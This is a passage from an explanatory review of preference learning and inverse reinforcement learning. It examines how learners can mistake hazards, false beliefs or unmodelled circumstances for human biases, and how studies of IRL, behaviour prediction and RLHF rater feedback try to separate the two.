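A wrong discount factor may compensate for this error. Suppose a perfectly patient person faces a 5% chance each day that everything they have been promised will disappear. A reward due in t days is then worth 0.95ᵗ times its full value to them, exactly as if they had a discount factor of 0.95 and faced no hazard. A learner that assumes no hazard and fits the discount factor to their choices will infer 0.95 and predict their behaviour perfectly, even though it is wrong about both the hazard and their patience.

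The errors stop cancelling when an assistant tries to remove the supposed impatience. Suppose the person can have $100 now or $150 in ten days. They take the $100, because the hazard reduces the expected value of the later payment to $150 × 0.95¹⁰ = $89.81. An assistant that resets the discount factor to 1 but still doesn't account for the hazard values the later payment at $150 and waits, which costs the person $10.19 on average.

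A hazard that differs from one promise to another is harder to mistake for a discount factor, because no single factor fits all the choices. If the person doesn't know how large the hazard is, their discounting of a new promise follows Sozou's hyperbolic curve, so a learner with hyperbolic discounting built in can easily attribute the hazard's effect to bias. To represent the hazard properly, the learner has to include how long the promise has already held in its description of each situation.

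Learners can also be wrong about which options a person had. For example, someone who takes $100 today because a debt collector is at the door didn't really have the option of waiting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this error can be catastrophic.

### When the bias model is correct

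Even a correct bias model may not be enough to undo a bias, because people with different wishes can behave identically, as the two gym members did.

Skalse and Abate prove that when episodes have limited length, a learner can tell from the behaviour of a noisy hyperbolic discounter how much better one action seems than another in each situation, but not how good the situation seems overall. This leaves exactly one number undetermined for each situation, because the learner can shift the value of every action there by the same amount, and adjust the rewards at other steps to match, without changing any prediction.

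These free numbers are harmless if the learner is only used to predict the same hyperbolic discounter in the same world. They matter when it calculates what the person would do without the bias, because the adjustments cancel only under the original discount curve. The result holds for both naive and sophisticated people. Skalse and Abate also consider a resolute person, who makes a plan at the start and keeps to it even after their preferences change. They don't characterise this person's free numbers exactly, but they prove that the same kind of ambiguity arises.

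The exception mentioned earlier, in which the two discount curves agree over the first step, helps little. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward one step away by 1/(1 + k), so the exponential discount factor would have to equal this number. For k = 1 it would be 0.5, which hardly corrects for impatience. For a factor of 0.99, k would have to be about 0.01, leaving almost no short-term impatience to correct. Even then, the ambiguity returns in some worlds if the curves differ at later steps.

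These theorems assume that the learner knows the person's true discount curve. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens when the learner assumes the wrong curve, which is the case that matters most for a sensible person labelled impatient.

### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Hong and colleagues conclude that more accurate models of behaviour lead to more accurate inferred rewards, while Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can make the inferred rewards badly wrong. Both conclusions can be right, partly because the two groups count different things as errors.

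Confusing the tea drinker with the coffee drinker gives a squared error of only 0.008² = 0.000064 on Hong and colleagues' measure. On Skalse and Abate's scale the distance is 1, the largest possible, because the two people rank the drinks in opposite orders. If the learner is choosing what to serve, the smaller number is a better guide, since neither person minds much which drink they get. But an optimiser that uses only the ranking will serve the wrong drink every time.

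A wrong noise level has the opposite effect. If the true reward is 3 and the learner infers 6 because it assumes half the correct β, the squared error is 9 but the policies are still ranked correctly. Skalse and Abate criticise the squared distance for both reasons. They add that several reward functions fit the data equally well in most real cases, which contradicts Hong and colleagues' assumption that only one does.

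The two studies also differ in which rewards they allow. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover every reward function, including ones in which enormous amounts nearly cancel, and a single bad case rules out a guarantee. In Hong and colleagues' grids, only the value of the goal was unknown, so such a case could not arise. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards can remove the problem. For example, if a person can be rewarded at only one step, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best, so assuming the wrong one does no harm by that standard.

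*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the person's error by assuming that some reward function close to the true one explains the behaviour, as when someone is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task. Under this assumption, the learned rewards carry over to new situations about as well as the person's own behaviour does. But a constant error remains that more demonstrations cannot remove.

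Such assumptions help only if they are true. A learner that considers only how much a person values money has few reward functions to choose from, and its estimates may be very stable. But the woman who would miss her rent also cares about late fees and keeping her home, so her true reward function isn't among those the learner considers. Likewise, if the designers have left out the hazards a person faces, there may be no nearby reward function that explains that person's choices.

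Designers could measure these errors in their own system before anyone relies on it, with a small change to Chan and colleagues' method. They would simulate patient people who face unreliable promises or careful people who have bills to pay, run the learner with its built-in bias model on their choices, and compare the inferred rewards with the true ones.

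## Learning the bias from data

Designers who don't know which mistakes people make could let the learner infer the behavioural model from examples. Shah and colleagues tested this idea. They describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student misjudged how long the work would take, but a learner with hyperbolic discounting built in might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on this inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

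Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when the bias is learned from data, so Shah and colleagues needed extra assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They also needed either to know what the person wanted in some of the tasks or to assume that the person plans almost optimally.

### A neural network that plans like a person

Shah and colleagues modelled behaviour with a neural network that takes a map and the reward on each square, and gives the probability of each move from each square. The network repeats a calculation like the Bellman update ten times, computing each square's value from those of its neighbours. An ordinary planner uses a fixed rule for this calculation, but the network has adjustable weights, so training can make it plan short-sightedly or too cautiously.

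Training makes many small adjustments, each of which brings the network's predicted moves closer to the person's actual moves. If the learner holds the rewards fixed and adjusts the weights, it learns how the person plans. If it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards, it learns what the person wants. Shah and colleagues combined these steps in two ways:

- With known rewards, the learner fits the weights on tasks whose rewards the designers supply. It then freezes the weights and infers the rewards in other tasks.
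- Without known rewards, the learner first trains the network to copy a simulated optimal planner and uses it to make a first estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the weights and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The people were simulated agents in random 14×14 grids with walls and seven squares that gave rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally. The others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each of these six types also had a noisy version. The learner observed 8,000 demonstrations, each showing how an agent would move from every square of one grid. When the learner was given the rewards for 7,000 of these, it fit the planner to them and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000.

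Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the attainable true reward this plan earned. For comparison, they trained the same network to copy an optimal or a noisily rational planner, without adapting it to the person. They also tried an exact planner that assumes optimality. The table gives the averages overall and separately for people with and without noise.

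| Learner | People without noise | Noisy people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network fitted on known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that starts optimal and trains jointly | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

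Both learned planners did better on average than either fixed assumption, but much of the gain came from learning how noisy people were. Among people without noise, the network that assumed optimality did about as well as the learned planners, although five of the six types of people were biased. Learning the bias itself helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters. For the naive ones, the share rose from 77.3% under an assumption of noisy rationality to 98.5% with a planner learned from known rewards. The same change lowered the share from 84.1% to 79.2% for noisy overconfident people.

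Using a neural network also has a drawback, because it only approximates good planning. For an optimal person, the exact planner earned 98.1% of the attainable reward and the network fitted on known rewards earned 86.9%. The main text reports 86.2% for the method without known rewards, but the full results list that figure under a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards. The full results list 88.5% for joint training, which is how Shah and colleagues define the method.

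Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That is true for people who make no random errors, whose rewards the exact planner inferred best even when they were biased. For people who do make random errors, the exact planner did much worse on average than the learned ones because it assumed there were no such errors. An exact planner that allows for random errors would have been a fairer comparison, but they did not test one.

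The method without known rewards depends on starting from an optimal planner. When Shah and colleagues skipped this step, joint training earned 2.6% of the attainable reward and alternating training earned −3.9%. Without this step, nothing in the method favours reading a person as seeking rewards over reading them as having the opposite wishes and avoiding rewards.

Yet joint training without the optimal start predicted people's moves best, even though it had learned almost nothing about what they wanted. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version with the optimal start. The exact planner had learned the most about what the person wanted but predicted only 25.7% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good.

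### Rewards that only seem known

Shah and colleagues knew the true rewards because they had written the simulation. With real people, the "known" rewards are the experimenters' assumptions about what participants want, and any preference the experimenters leave out can end up in the learned planner as a bias.

Suppose researchers offer people a choice between various sums today and a $100 voucher next week, and record the voucher as worth $100. The participants know from experience that a fifth of such vouchers never arrive, so they take any sum above $80. A network fitted to these choices learns to reduce the value of every reward a week away by 20%. It therefore models the participants as if they were impatient, even though the researchers didn't build in that assumption.

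One participant later pays $60 for a theatre ticket for next week, from a box office that always delivers. The play must be worth at least $60 to them, but the learner infers at least $75. An assistant using that estimate might then pay $70 for a similar ticket that the person values at only $62. With 8,000 demonstrations instead of 80, the network would learn the same mistake more precisely, because the missing hazard affects every choice about the vouchers.

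Some assumptions about rewards are safer. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work that estimated people's driving skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is undesirable, which few drivers would dispute. The paper proposes training a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour without learning a planner first, but someone still has to label the training examples with rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an argument that the features in a reward function inevitably miss some of what an expert cared about. For example, if researchers tell the woman who is short of rent to win as much as she can, she may still refuse bets because of the late fees.

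### Optimal on the wrong map

Starting from an optimal planner means the rewards don't have to be known, but the planner is optimal only for the world as the learner represents it. Suppose a path across a field takes 4 minutes and the road around it takes 10. The field often has a bull in it, which the learner's map doesn't show. Someone who always takes the road is planning well, but judged by the map, they seem to waste 6 minutes each time.

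The learner can explain the detour by giving the field a penalty, as if the person disliked it. An assistant would then also take the road, which does no harm while the bull is in the field, but it would keep avoiding the field after the farmer moved the bull. The learner could instead adjust its model of the person's planning to be too cautious everywhere. An assistant that corrected for this supposed caution would send the person across the field with the bull.

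The learner starts with an optimal planner and adjusts the rewards first, so it may be more likely to settle on the penalty. But more observations of the person taking the road will not add the bull to the learner's map.

### One planner for every task

The learned planner has a single set of weights, so it carries a habit from one task to the next. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, a driver with years of experience in North Dakota may have learned to look out for ice, while one from southern California may have learned to ignore it.

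The Californian's habit is sensible at home, where it saves attention for other hazards. The same habit becomes a dangerous mistake if they drive into the mountains in winter without adjusting. A network could learn the habit perfectly and still not show whether it needs correcting, because that depends on the driving conditions.

Researchers can avoid assuming that a bias is constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), for instance, lets foresight depend on the person's situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that several methods for learning people's mistakes also assume that people's behaviour stays fixed over time. A more flexible planner can represent more kinds of people, but it also allows more explanations of the same choices, so the learner needs more evidence to choose among them.

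### Inferring what the person believes

A learner can sometimes avoid the label of bias by assuming that people plan well according to their own beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer these beliefs from behaviour. In their model, a person chooses by noisy rationality but calculates the value of action a in situation s as

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

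where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the person gives to reaching situation s′, which may differ from the true one. The learner fits T on tasks with known rewards and then uses it to infer the rewards in new tasks.

A single task may not reveal what someone believes their actions will do. If a person is trying to reach a flag, any behaviour makes sense if they think every action leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, since the same beliefs must explain the person's behaviour in all of them. The researchers can also limit the beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce.

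Twelve people played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. They often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and in the beliefs fitted to their play, the game ran slower than it really did. An assistant then worked out where each player expected an action to take the spacecraft, and replaced the action with the one that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

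Reddy and colleagues also inferred rewards from simulated people with false beliefs. A learner that assumed the beliefs were true failed, while one that had first learned the beliefs from known rewards succeeded. Inferring beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) recovered both together for simulated foragers, but it only had to estimate a set of parameters relevant to the task.

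This approach would help someone who doesn't know about a hazard that the designers have included. But Reddy and colleagues assume that the learner knows how the world works, so a person who knows more than the designers will seem to have a false belief. Suppose a player steers left of the landing pad because a crosswind will push the craft right, but the learner's physics leaves out the wind. The assistant will replace the player's action with one that would reach the pad in still air, and the wind will carry the craft past the pad.

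An inferred belief is easier to check than an inferred bias. Designers who learn that players expect a crosswind can measure the wind, but no similar measurement would show that someone is too impatient. The learner may still infer the wrong belief, because behaviour only partly determines a person's model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what we can predict about an agent despite this uncertainty.

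### Fitting the noise level

A more modest approach is to learn how much to trust people's choices, but not which mistakes they make. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) give people a known reward function to pursue, find the noise level β that best explains their behaviour, and then use this β to infer other rewards.

They found that setting β too high does more damage than setting it too low. Suppose a learner is deciding whether a person values tea one unit more than coffee or one unit less. The person prefers tea but picks coffee by mistake. This choice divides the learner's odds that the person prefers tea by 2.7 if β = 1, and by 148 if β = 5.

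In simulations, fitting β improved the inferred rewards for short-sighted people and for those who focused on the most intense moments of an experience, but not for optimists. The best β for short-sighted people was similar across reward functions, so it carried over to new tasks, while the best β for optimists varied more. Even when fitting helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the true bias.

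Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who steered through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from their steering. It made little difference for the comparisons, because people answered those almost optimally.

A low β reduces the harm of mislabelling because it makes the learner more cautious without assuming which way the person errs. But if the person has a systematic reason that the learner doesn't know about, a low β only delays the wrong conclusion. In the tea and coffee example, 100 choices that all point the wrong way make a learner with β = 0.1 as confident as 10 such choices would at β = 1.

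The method also depends on people adopting the known rewards. Ghosal and colleagues explicitly assume that researchers can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. If participants also care about other things, a learner will treat some of their sensible choices as noise.

### What a driver overlooks

Banerjee and colleagues infer a more specific limit, the driver's attention. A driver in their model considers a set of objects C with a probability proportional to

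exp(value of the plan made with C − number of objects in C + bias towards C)

Banerjee and colleagues tested how well a learner would do without this model by simulating a driver with a moderate tendency to overlook ice. They gave the learner the true rewards but let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the noise and discounting. Its best explanation still fitted the behaviour poorly. The original driver crossed two patches of ice between traffic cones about equally often, but the learner's model of the driver mostly crossed only the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

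Behaviour can therefore be evidence for a bias if the learner considers only a limited range of rewards. The attention model also worked in a more realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. The 215 simulated drivers differed in how much attention they gave to vehicles moving in different ways relative to their own. Banerjee and colleagues could reliably estimate these tendencies from 80 drives per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving each.

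The method has not yet been tested on human drivers, and it relies on a list of possible tendencies chosen in advance. A real driver might cross the ice because they have winter tyres. If the learner has no information about the tyres, it could infer that the driver failed to notice the ice, and an assistant might keep warning the driver about ice they had already seen.

### Models that predict almost any choice

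Researchers can now predict people's choices without specifying a bias. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They trained it only to predict participants' responses. It gave the actual responses of people it had not seen a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the models psychologists had developed for particular tasks. It did better than those models in all but one experiment.

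Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built a far smaller model around established ideas about memory and learning. It predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. In simulations of people, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that the original researchers had reported, but missed others, including an effect of wording in moral dilemmas. Binz and Schulz suggest that it often failed on language and social tasks because it lacked knowledge that people acquire outside the laboratory. People also learn about broken promises and overdraft fees outside the laboratory.

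Even a perfect predictor would not show which part of a choice was a mistake. It would supply the person's whole policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes the learner has. If Centaur correctly predicts that someone will take $100 today instead of $110 tomorrow, the prediction does not show whether they are impatient or doubt that the $110 will arrive.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur provides no account of the mechanisms of thought. They add that calling behaviour boundedly rational is meaningful only if we specify the bounds, such as how much effort thinking takes. A designer would need that information to decide whether a shortcut was worth taking, and Centaur doesn't supply it.

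An accurate model may not depend on the same information as the people it predicts. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this with simulated people who repeatedly chose among four options, following known decision rules that used only the rewards they had received from each. Guessing would give the option they chose next a probability of 25%. A language model given their past choices but no rewards gave it a typical probability of 62%, compared with 68% when the model was also given the rewards.

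Xie then took the language model whose input included rewards and replaced each person's reward history with someone else's. This raised the true decision rule's log loss by 2.07 but the language model's by only 0.19. A researcher who studied the language model instead of the people could wrongly conclude that rewards had little effect on the people's choices.

To infer preferences from such predictions, researchers have to add assumptions. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) used a general predictive model to estimate people's choices in one area, such as losses, from their choices in others, then fitted a second model that splits choices into one systematic utility function and one random component. In such a model, a regular tendency to avoid losses counts as part of what people want. Another designer could use the same predictions but treat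 that tendency as a bias.

Predictive models could still help designers plan better tests. For example, a designer could use Centaur to predict whether people would wait for the $110 if a bank guaranteed it, and then run the most informative version of the experiment with real people. The predictions would be most useful where the training data include similar changes in reliability.

### Biased feedback in language-model training

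Developers of language models also have to decide how much to trust people's choices. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a common approach gives each rater a single rationality number that stays the same in every context. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter and colleagues instead set β separately for each choice:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

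D is another language model's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. θ sets the value of D around which the learner discounts the choice, and k sets how sharply it does so. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice rated 10% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.98, and one rated 90% likely gets 0.02.

This is a gentler correction than a built-in bias model, because the learner mostly ignores a suspicious choice instead of reinterpreting it. But it still depends on a list of mistakes that someone chose. The test questions came from two datasets designed to trigger biases such as overconfidence, neglect of sample size and the gambler's fallacy, and the datasets determined which answers counted as unbiased. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias in the larger dataset to correct the judging model's systematic errors.

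In that dataset, the benefit depended heavily on how well the judging model agreed with the labels. The method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the model was more than 85% accurate, but by at most 1 point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. If a dataset labels a sensible answer as biased, a judging model that agrees more closely with the labels will therefore remove that answer more effectively.

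Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say may be paternalistic. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. Gigerenzer disputes some of those experiments, including ones on people's intuitions about chance, so the reply is strongest for errors that nobody would defend once they had been explained.

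In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) look for inconsistency instead of particular biases. They argue that raters sometimes have no real opinion, or form one on the spot based on how a question is asked. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. Some raters may be inconsistent because they answer carelessly, others because they find a case difficult and keep reconsidering it. Before deciding whether to remove inconsistent raters, developers could ask them why they changed their answers.

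Raters' working conditions may also affect their ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that this is a plausible source of distortion and proposes a way to audit it. Suppose a company pays raters for each comparison, and some of them favour short answers because these are quicker to check. These raters are responding sensibly to the pay scheme, but a chatbot trained on their choices may give users less detail than they want.

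## Staying uncertain about the bias

A preference learner doesn't have to settle in advance whether a person is biased. It can start with a list of explanations for how the person chooses, some of which treat a pattern as a mistake and some as good sense, and give each one a probability. For every explanation m and reward function R, it then applies Bayes' rule:

P(m, R | choices) ∝ P(m) × P(R) × P(choices | m, R)

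The learner can add these probabilities over all reward functions to get the probability of each explanation, or over all explanations to get its beliefs about what the person wants.

The learner that Evans and colleagues built was partly uncertain about the bias, since it considered three types of agent. But none of the three discounted future rewards because promises can fail. The learner of Shah and colleagues could represent many more ways of planning, but it settled on a single planner instead of continuing to consider several.

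### Doubt about strength and doubt about the label

Uncertainty about the strength of a bias doesn't prevent mislabelling. In the earlier example of the acquaintance who breaks one promise in five, each $100 the person takes raises the probability the learner assigns to that person being impatient. This happens even if the learner starts with a broad prior over k that includes zero.

To avoid this, the learner needs a second hypothesis, that the same choices come from doubt about the payment. The learner is then uncertain whether the pattern is a bias.

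Most methods that adapt to a person adjust only the strength of the bias. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, fixed the type of bias in advance and inferred only how strong it was. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* surveys methods that vary the noise level β with the kind of feedback or the rater's expertise. These methods change how far the learner trusts a choice, but they still treat whatever the rewards don't explain as error.

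### A learner that starts at 70/30

Suppose a learner gives a 70% probability to a person being a hyperbolic discounter and 30% to their being a hazard-wary Bayesian, both with k = 1. As the earlier calculation showed, both would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, and both would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. If each gives these answers 90% of the time, an answer multiplies both probabilities by the same number:

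0.7 × 0.9 : 0.3 × 0.9 = 70 : 30

A thousand such answers would leave the learner where it began.

The two come apart on day 30, when the person can take the $100 or wait one more day. Say the hyperbolic discounter waits with probability 0.1 and the Bayesian with probability 0.9. If the person waits, the probability of hyperbolic discounting falls to

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.34 = 21%

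If the person takes the $100, the probability rises to 0.63/0.66, or 95%. The learner therefore learns more from one follow-up than from any number of questions asked on a single day. A second follow-up in which the person waits again would lower the probability to 3%, if the person's slips on the two occasions are independent.

The learner can go wrong if no available observation separates the explanations, or if the right explanation is missing from its list. For example, if the person takes the $100 on day 30 because of an unexpected vet's bill, the learner assigns a 95% probability to hyperbolic discounting, although neither of its explanations is true.

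*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes being unsure which model on a list is correct from suspecting that none of them is. Bayes' rule handles only the first kind of uncertainty. One remedy is to add a catch-all explanation that predicts nothing in particular. Suppose it has a prior of 10%, leaving 63% and 27% for the other two explanations, and gives each choice a 50% probability. If someone waits at five of ten follow-ups, which neither the hyperbolic discounter nor the Bayesian would be likely to do, the catch-all's probability rises to 95% and the designers know that they have left something out.

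But the catch-all doesn't help in the vet's bill example. After the person takes the $100, hyperbolic discounting still has a probability of 88%, because it predicted the choice well. The learner can detect a missing explanation only when it leads to choices that the listed ones predict badly.

Another remedy is to act more cautiously than the list warrants. The same paper describes a criterion from decision theory that considers, for each listed model q, unlisted models p as well. It values an action at the lowest figure that any p gives for

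expected utility under p + c(p, q)

where c is a penalty for departing from q. Suppose an assistant's listed model implies that waiting for the $110 gains the person $10, while an unlisted one, in which a bill is due, implies that waiting costs them $50. With a penalty of 20, waiting is worth −30 and the assistant leaves the $100 alone. With a penalty of 70, the unlisted model comes to +20, so the value stays at 10 and the assistant waits. The designers have to choose the penalty, and the person's choices can't tell them what it should be.

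### Choosing questions for their information

A learner that can ask questions should ask the ones whose answers reduce its uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 0 bits when the learner is certain and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two explanations. At 70/30 it is 0.88 bits. Asking about $100 today or $110 tomorrow doesn't change the entropy, but the day-30 follow-up reduces it to 0.43 bits on average.

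*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this measure to teach robots. In one example, a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee, keeping it away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to people. A learner that assumed the person was paying attention to everything they cared about could conclude that they don't mind hot coffee near someone's face.

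Their robot first works out which features of the task the person taught well, which they neglected and which don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, but treats its estimate for distance to people as unknown. It then shows the person pairs of movements, chosen so that the answers will be informative, and asks which is better. Because the robot is now most uncertain about distance to people, the movements in a pair tend to differ in that distance. The robot also tells the person what to focus on when comparing them.

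In simulations, this starting point did up to 30.8% better than standard active preference learning when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both the starting point and the explanations significantly improved the inferred rewards, and each increased the benefit of the other.

The robot in these experiments was uncertain about rewards but not about whether a pattern was a bias. The same measure works for a list of explanations, as the day-30 example shows, but someone has to write the list. Telling people what to focus on can also mislead the robot, because when it gives an explanation, its model assumes that the person's answer depends only on the features it named. If the person also noticed that one movement nearly knocked over a bowl, the robot will attribute the answer to the wrong feature.

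### Comparing partial courses of action

A person who takes an odd route may want something unusual or may be wrong about where the route leads. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how comparisons can separate the two. The learner shows someone two short stretches of behaviour and asks which is better. In their model, the person scores each stretch by

sum of the rewards along it + V(where it ends)

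where V is how much reward the person expects from there on. V may rest on false beliefs.

They illustrate this with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. With made-up numbers, suppose the treasure is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1. Stretch A goes one step left, to the edge. Stretch B goes two steps right, which leaves the treasure two steps away, so its score is −2 + 8 = 6. Someone who knows that the edge is a dead end sees that the treasure is then five steps away, and scores A at −1 + 5 = 4. Someone who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right believes the treasure is then one step away, and scores A at −1 + 9 = 8.

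A learner that assumes the second person understands the grid infers from their preference for A that they like the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's learner estimates the rewards and V separately. It can do this because two stretches that end on the same square have the same V, so a preference between them depends only on the rewards along the way.

They prove that if a person's comparisons fit this model and two further assumptions hold, the inferred rewards rank complete courses of action as the person would, even if the person's beliefs are false. They also simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5×5 grid, one of whom thought it could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in that test the two options in each pair always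 ended on different squares. Learning was faster when both options in every pair ended on the same square.

The simulated people followed the model exactly and answered 15,000 questions about 25 squares, which no real person would do. None of the three learning methods that Marklund and Van Roy compare is sure to recover the right rewards if people instead judge each step by how far it falls short of the best one and have false beliefs about which step is best. Their theory also gives later rewards the same weight as earlier ones, so it can't represent impatience.

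Fixing the ending could still help with the person who was promised $110. The value of an open promise, like that of a stretch ending on an uncertain square, depends on what the person expects to happen. So the learner could ask them to compare two finished stories, one in which they receive $100 today and one in which they waited and the $110 arrived. Doubt about the promise no longer matters, so the Bayesian should prefer the $110. A hyperbolic discounter may still prefer the $100, though people can be more patient in stories than with cash in front of them.

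### Learning from borderline decisions

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that in one simple setting a person's own uncertainty makes their preferences easier to infer, not harder as we might expect. Their running example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor's decisions in borderline cases reveal how they weigh a missed heart attack against a needless treatment. If every case were clear, all competent doctors would make the same decisions, and nobody could tell how they weigh the two errors.

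Let c be the cost of a needless treatment and 1 − c the cost of a missed heart attack. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If a doctor treats patients above 20% and sends the others home, then c = 0.2, and a missed heart attack matters four times as much to that doctor as a needless treatment. To estimate c to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

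ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, p is 1, and 74 decisions give c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, it takes 738. If there are none, Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can find c, however many decisions it observes.

Their most relevant result covers a learner that doesn't know which measurements a doctor ignores. A hurried doctor, for example, may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. The learner can still recover c exactly in the long run by considering every possible set of measurements, under a technical condition on how the corresponding rules differ. The number of decisions it needs then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

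The learner is uncertain about the type of mistake, and the proof requires the true type to be among those it considers. A doctor who treats a patient because they look grey and sweaty is using information that the medical record may not contain. No set of recorded measurements would then explain the decision correctly, and the learner could misjudge c. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the learner knows how risky each case is and that the doctor minimises expected cost, which excludes the distorted probabilities of prospect theory. They proved theorems and ran no experiment with real doctors.

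Designers could use borderline decisions to measure patience. Suppose a payer everyone trusts offers either $100 today or a lottery ticket that pays $300 tomorrow with a stated chance. If we ignore risk aversion, a patient person switches to the ticket when the chance passes 1/3. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 switches at 2/3, because the prize is worth only $150 to them today. A 50% chance separates the two, because the patient person takes the ticket and the discounter takes the $100. At 10% both would take the $100, and at 90% both would take the ticket.

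### Changing the circumstances

A learner can also change the situation and watch what the person does. In the 70/30 example, a bank could promise on the first day that the $110 will be paid. If the person believes the promise, their choice distinguishes between the explanations just as well as the follow-up on day 30 does, and takes a day instead of a month.

The learner should allow for people who don't believe the bank's guarantee. Suppose half of all hazard-wary people distrust the bank. A Bayesian then waits with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the person takes the $100 despite the guarantee, the probability of hyperbolic discounting rises to 81% instead of 95%.

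*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* develops a method for choosing which environments to try. The learner first watches an expert in each available environment, then picks the one that will reveal most about what it doesn't know. With 100 random mazes to choose from, a version that skipped the first phase learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a learner that went through the mazes in turn did from 100.

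The method often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any of the goals. These mazes were useful because the simulated expert wandered evenly in them, which showed that no non-goal square was worth more than the others. Choosing between environments gave no advantage when they all revealed the same things. If none of the available environments reveals some part of the rewards that matters elsewhere, more demonstrations can't remove the resulting error. A learner that can never vary the reliability of a promise has this problem.

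The method assumes a nearly optimal expert, so designers who want to tell a bias from a sensible response would have to use the same approach with a list of behavioural models.

### When no choice can separate the explanations

Some explanations fit every choice a person could make. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) gives an example with three options, here called an apple, a banana and cherries. Someone takes the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherries, the cherries over the apple, and the apple when all three are available. No single ranking explains these choices, and these four menus are the only ones that offer a choice.

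Three well-known theories can explain these choices. In one, the person eliminates some options by one criterion and then chooses among the rest by another. In the other two, which are theories of limited attention, the person has a fixed ranking but sometimes fails to consider an option. Akgün and Gerasimou found 12 ways to fit the choices with the first theory, and 11 and 6 with the other two. In one of the limited-attention explanations, the apple is the person's favourite, but they overlook it when only cherries are beside it. In another, the apple is their least favourite, and they take it from the full bowl because they consider nothing else.

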